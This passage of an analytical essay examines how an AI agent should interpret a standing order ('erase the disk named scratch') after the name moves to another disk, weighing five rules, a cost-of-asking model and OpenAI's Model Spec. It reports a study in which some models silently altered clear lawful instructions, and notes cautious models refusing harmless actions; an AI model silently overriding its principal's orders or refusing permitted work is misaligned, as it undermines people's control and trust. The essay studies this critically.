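- **Ask:** if the old and new referents differ, do nothing until the principal says which she means.

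Wednesday's renaming could fit either of two situations. In the first, the administrator meant the nightly job to erase whichever disk now has the name. Disk B is now the office's temporary storage, the customer records are safely elsewhere, and the payroll is on disk A. In the second, the administrator was tidying up the names and forgot about the nightly job. Disk A still holds the temporary files, and disk B has the only copy of the customer records.

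| Rule | If the administrator meant the erasure to follow the name | If the administrator forgot about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | the agent erases the payroll | the agent erases the temporary files |
| Follow | the agent erases the temporary files | the agent erases the customer records |
| Overlap | the agent erases nothing | the agent erases nothing |
| Purpose | the agent erases disk B | the agent erases disk A |
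| Ask | the agent erases disk B once Ortiz answers | the agent erases disk A once Ortiz answers |

Keep and Follow each lead to one success and one disaster. Overlap avoids both disasters but lets temporary files pile up. Purpose does best, but only because the example assumes the agent knows what the job is for and can recognise a temporary file.

Asking works only if the agent tells Ortiz that "scratch" now refers to a different disk and what is on each disk. She didn't rename the disks and may not know that anyone did. If the agent just asks, "Shall I erase scratch?", she will think of disk A and say yes in both versions.

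### When asking is worth the trouble

Let *g* be the gain from erasing the right disk, *L* the loss from erasing the wrong one, *c* the cost of asking, and *p* the probability that the principal would want the agent to use the new referent. Then:

Value of acting on the new referent: *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Value of asking: *g* − *c*

Asking earns *g* for certain because the answer leads the agent to the right disk either way. Acting at once is better when *pg* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *g* − *c*, which simplifies to

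1 − *p* < *c*/(*g* + *L*).

The left side is the agent's doubt about the new referent. Suppose *g* = 1 and *c* = 0.2. If a wrong erasure does as much harm as a right one does good (*L* = 1), the agent can tolerate 10% doubt. If it does a thousand times as much harm, the agent can tolerate about 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000. An agent is unlikely to estimate its doubt that precisely, so it should ask whenever a mistake would be that serious.

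Doing nothing scores 0, so asking is better than skipping the job only if *c* is less than *g*. If tonight's erasure matters less than letting Ortiz sleep, the agent should skip it and tell her in the morning.

The calculation assumes that the agent has noticed the change, and that the principal answers correctly and in time. Suppose instead that there is a chance *h* that she approves the new referent without thinking. Asking then helps only in the remaining cases, and acting at once is better when

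1 − *p* < *c*/((1 − *h*)(*g* + *L*)).

If the principal approves half of all requests without reading them, the tolerated doubt for *L* = 1 doubles to 20%. Asking is less useful, so it is worth doing less often, but that doesn't make acting safe. With *L* = 1,000, a doubt of 1% and a principal who approves 90% of requests unread, erasing disk B is worth −9.0, asking is worth −8.2 and leaving the disk alone is worth 0. The agent should leave it alone until the principal gives an answer that she has clearly thought about. Asking her to choose between disk A and disk B would help, because "yes" wouldn't answer the question.

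### What changes the answer

Making a mistake reversible can matter more than making it less likely. Suppose backing up disk B adds a loss of 0.1 but reduces the loss from a wrong erasure from 1,000 to 1. Acting after the backup beats asking when 2(1 − *p*) + 0.1 < 0.2, so the agent can tolerate up to 5% doubt instead of 0.02%. However, a backup can't undo an email sent to the wrong person, and a payment can be hard to recover.

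The kind of change affects *p*. An agent that asked after every election whether to send the club's accounts to the new treasurer would be a nuisance, since the answer is nearly always yes. The agent should be less sure when a label has passed from one disk to another. When a boundary has moved or a definition has been revised, it can often divide the job. An insurer's agent could invite everyone who meets both the old and new definitions of obesity, and ask only about people who meet just one.

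Who made the change matters too. The agent should ignore an intruder's renaming. Otherwise, looking at the disk can help show what the person who renamed it intended. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 renamings in this office are meant to redirect the nightly job and the other 100 are tidying up. Suppose also that the newly named disk holds customer records in 1% of the first group (9 cases) and half of the second (50 cases). Before looking, the agent should be 90% confident that the renaming was meant to redirect the job. If it finds customer records, its confidence should drop to 15% (9 of 59 cases).

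Asking repeatedly is a burden, but one answer about a standing order can settle many nights. If a wrong erasure counts as a loss of 1 and nobody would notice the mistake for 30 nights, the doubt the agent can tolerate before asking falls from 10% to 0.2/(30 × 2), or about 0.3%. So the agent should ask once about each renaming and record the answer, instead of asking every night.

But too many questions make the answers worse. OpenAI (2025) warned in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, that repeated confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". This is a design judgement for which OpenAI gave no figures. For much the same reason, nobody read the warnings at Studco's credit union. Some of an agent's questions will be unnecessary, as many were in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment.

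None of this measures how quickly people stop reading an agent's questions, so the penalty of 0.2 is only illustrative. An office could estimate its own *h* by occasionally sending Ortiz a harmless request that she ought to refuse and checking whether she approves it.

### OpenAI's current rules

The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI published on October 29, 2026 includes an example of a referent change. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it as an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This is the Ask rule. Software can detect the change that triggers it, so the agent doesn't have to sense that something is wrong.

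An agent working this way for Studco would have paused before the first fraudulent payment. It might still have sent the money, because Studco's staff believed the false details and would probably have told it to go ahead. The person with the authority to answer doesn't always know the answer. In this case, the agent needed to get it from Olympic, through a phone number that Studco already had.

The Spec combines Ask with a limited version of Purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. But OpenAI also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". KIberblick reports that a preference inferred from context can never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. A model may therefore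 use its idea of Ortiz's purpose to interpret or question her order, but not to replace it without telling her.

Mowshowitz says a model should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. This works well for questions. If someone asks just after an election when the treasurer's term ends, the model can give both dates. It would be terrible advice for the disks, because covering both readings means erasing both. An agent that can't undo an action should do only what is right on every plausible reading, as in Overlap. The 2025 version was closer to this for agents, since it told them to minimise the irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

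Following the new referent is appropriate less often. A list of disk names is a tool output, which normally has no authority over the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explain that since October 2025 a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Following the list would meet that condition if the administrator meant to redirect the job, but not if the administrator forgot about the job.

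OpenAI chose the old referent (Keep) for the Model Spec itself. The 2025 version told the model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and "the specific version of the Model Spec that it was trained on", and to ignore earlier and later versions. Presumably this stops someone from pasting in a doctored Spec and calling it the latest one.

That version also listed deleting files among the side effects a model should control, and recommended backups and trial runs before irreversible steps. In one example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. The principle of controlling side effects has since moved from root level, where users can't override it, to user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an assessment that it makes little practical difference, because users could already permit side effects.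 If Ortiz tells the agent to skip backups, the risk is mostly hers, but the customers whose records are on disk B haven't agreed to it.

Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. The bill-paying example seems open to the same complaint, because new bank details are a familiar sign of fraud, whereas a renamed disk looks like routine maintenance. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

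### Objections to the rules

One objection to Keep is that most changes are probably repairs, and an agent that ignores them will go on using whatever somebody has replaced. But Ortiz can always redirect the agent with a new instruction, which takes her a minute and leaves no doubt about what she wants. This only works if she knows about the repair, so it fails when the administrator makes one without telling her, and it wouldn't have saved the payroll.

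Follow gives control of the agent to anyone who can edit the list of names. Restricting Follow to changes made by people with authority over the nightly job would exclude intruders. But the forgetful administrator may well have that authority, in which case the customer records would be no safer.

A label usually passes between two things with nothing in common, so Overlap leaves the agent doing nothing, which can also be harmful. After an election, for example, the club's accounts would go to nobody. The rule makes more sense for boundaries and definitions, where the old and new referents share most of their contents. For prohibitions, it has to be reversed so that the prohibition covers everything in either referent. If Ortiz has said, "Never write to the disk named archive," and the name moves to another disk, the cautious course is to write to neither disk.

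An agent that interprets instructions by their purpose may substitute its own judgement for its principal's. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested how often models do this when instructions are perfectly clear. AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted the cases in which a model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted about three-quarters of the time that it had substituted its own judgement.

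No instruction in these tasks had changed its referent, so the figures don't measure how models would handle the disks. But they do show that some models already depart from orders that need no interpretation, which makes it risky to tell a model simply to serve an order's purpose. The best reply is to let the purpose stop an action but not authorise a different one. An agent that finds customer records on disk B should leave them alone without waiting for permission, but it should ask before erasing disk A, which no longer has the name in Ortiz's order. Similarly, AlShikh's standard lets a model suggest changes as long as it keeps them clearly separate from the draft.

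Asking fails when nobody is available to answer, or when the person who answers is mistaken or has stopped reading. Santos-Grueiro's tests also showed that a cautious model can refuse every harmless action if it has no way to check. Looking at the disk first makes some questions unnecessary, and a safe default, such as skipping one night, makes the rest less urgent. For jobs where waiting is dangerous, such as keeping a hospital's power on, the principal has to choose the default in advance.

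### Recording what the words meant

An agent that doesn't notice the change will in effect use Follow, whichever of the five rules it is supposed to use. Suppose the agent notices 90% of renamings, 10% of renamings are ones Ortiz wouldn't want it to follow, and a wrong erasure carries a loss of 1,000. Unnoticed mistakes then cause an average loss of 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 per renaming, fifty times the loss from asking about it. Noticing more renamings would therefore help far more than setting a more exact threshold.

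The remedy is to record the intended referent and the purpose when the principal gives the instruction. Ortiz's original order was "Every night, erase the disk named scratch." She could have written:

> Every night at 2 a.m., erase the disk named scratch, which today is the disk with serial number 4471. The purpose is to free space by deleting temporary files that our programs can recreate. Before erasing, check that the serial number is still 4471 and that the disk holds only such files. If either check fails, erase nothing until I answer, and tell me which disk now has the name, who moved the name, if anyone did, and what is on both disks. This order ends on March 31 unless I renew it.

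In one version, the administrator meant the erasure to follow the name. The serial number no longer matches on Wednesday night, so Ortiz gets a message saying that disk A now holds the payroll. She confirms disk B, and the agent records the new serial number. In the other version, the administrator forgot about the job. Ortiz gets a similar message, sees the customer records on the list and tells the agent to carry on with disk A. She answers one question in each version. If somebody saves the payroll on disk A without renaming anything, the serial number still matches, but the check on the files stops the agent. Comparing the old and new referents would have missed this, because they are the same disk.

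The agent should also issue the final command by serial number, so that a renaming after the check makes no difference. Most of this takes Ortiz little effort, since software can fill in the serial number when she gives the order. Only she can supply the purpose, but she is already thinking about the disk on Monday, so asking her then disrupts her much less than asking at two in the morning.

OpenAI recommended in 2025 that agents keep a structured record of what the user has agreed to, including the permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and a point at which the agent must stop and get a new agreement. It suggested no field specifically for what the user's words referred to at the time, though a field for additional details could hold this. Payment systems have begun to keep related records. If somebody disputes a transaction, Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information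 each participant saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). Such a record helps settle the dispute afterwards, but to prevent the mistake, an agent has to compare the record with the current facts before it acts.

Ortiz's longer order still has a gap. A colleague's calculation might run for a week and save its partial results on disk A as temporary files. The office's programs could recreate them, but that would take another week. The files would pass both checks, and the agent would erase them. Ortiz could add a line about files that a program is still using, but she would first have to know about the calculation, or have an agent that asked her on Monday whether anything on the disk would be slow to replace.
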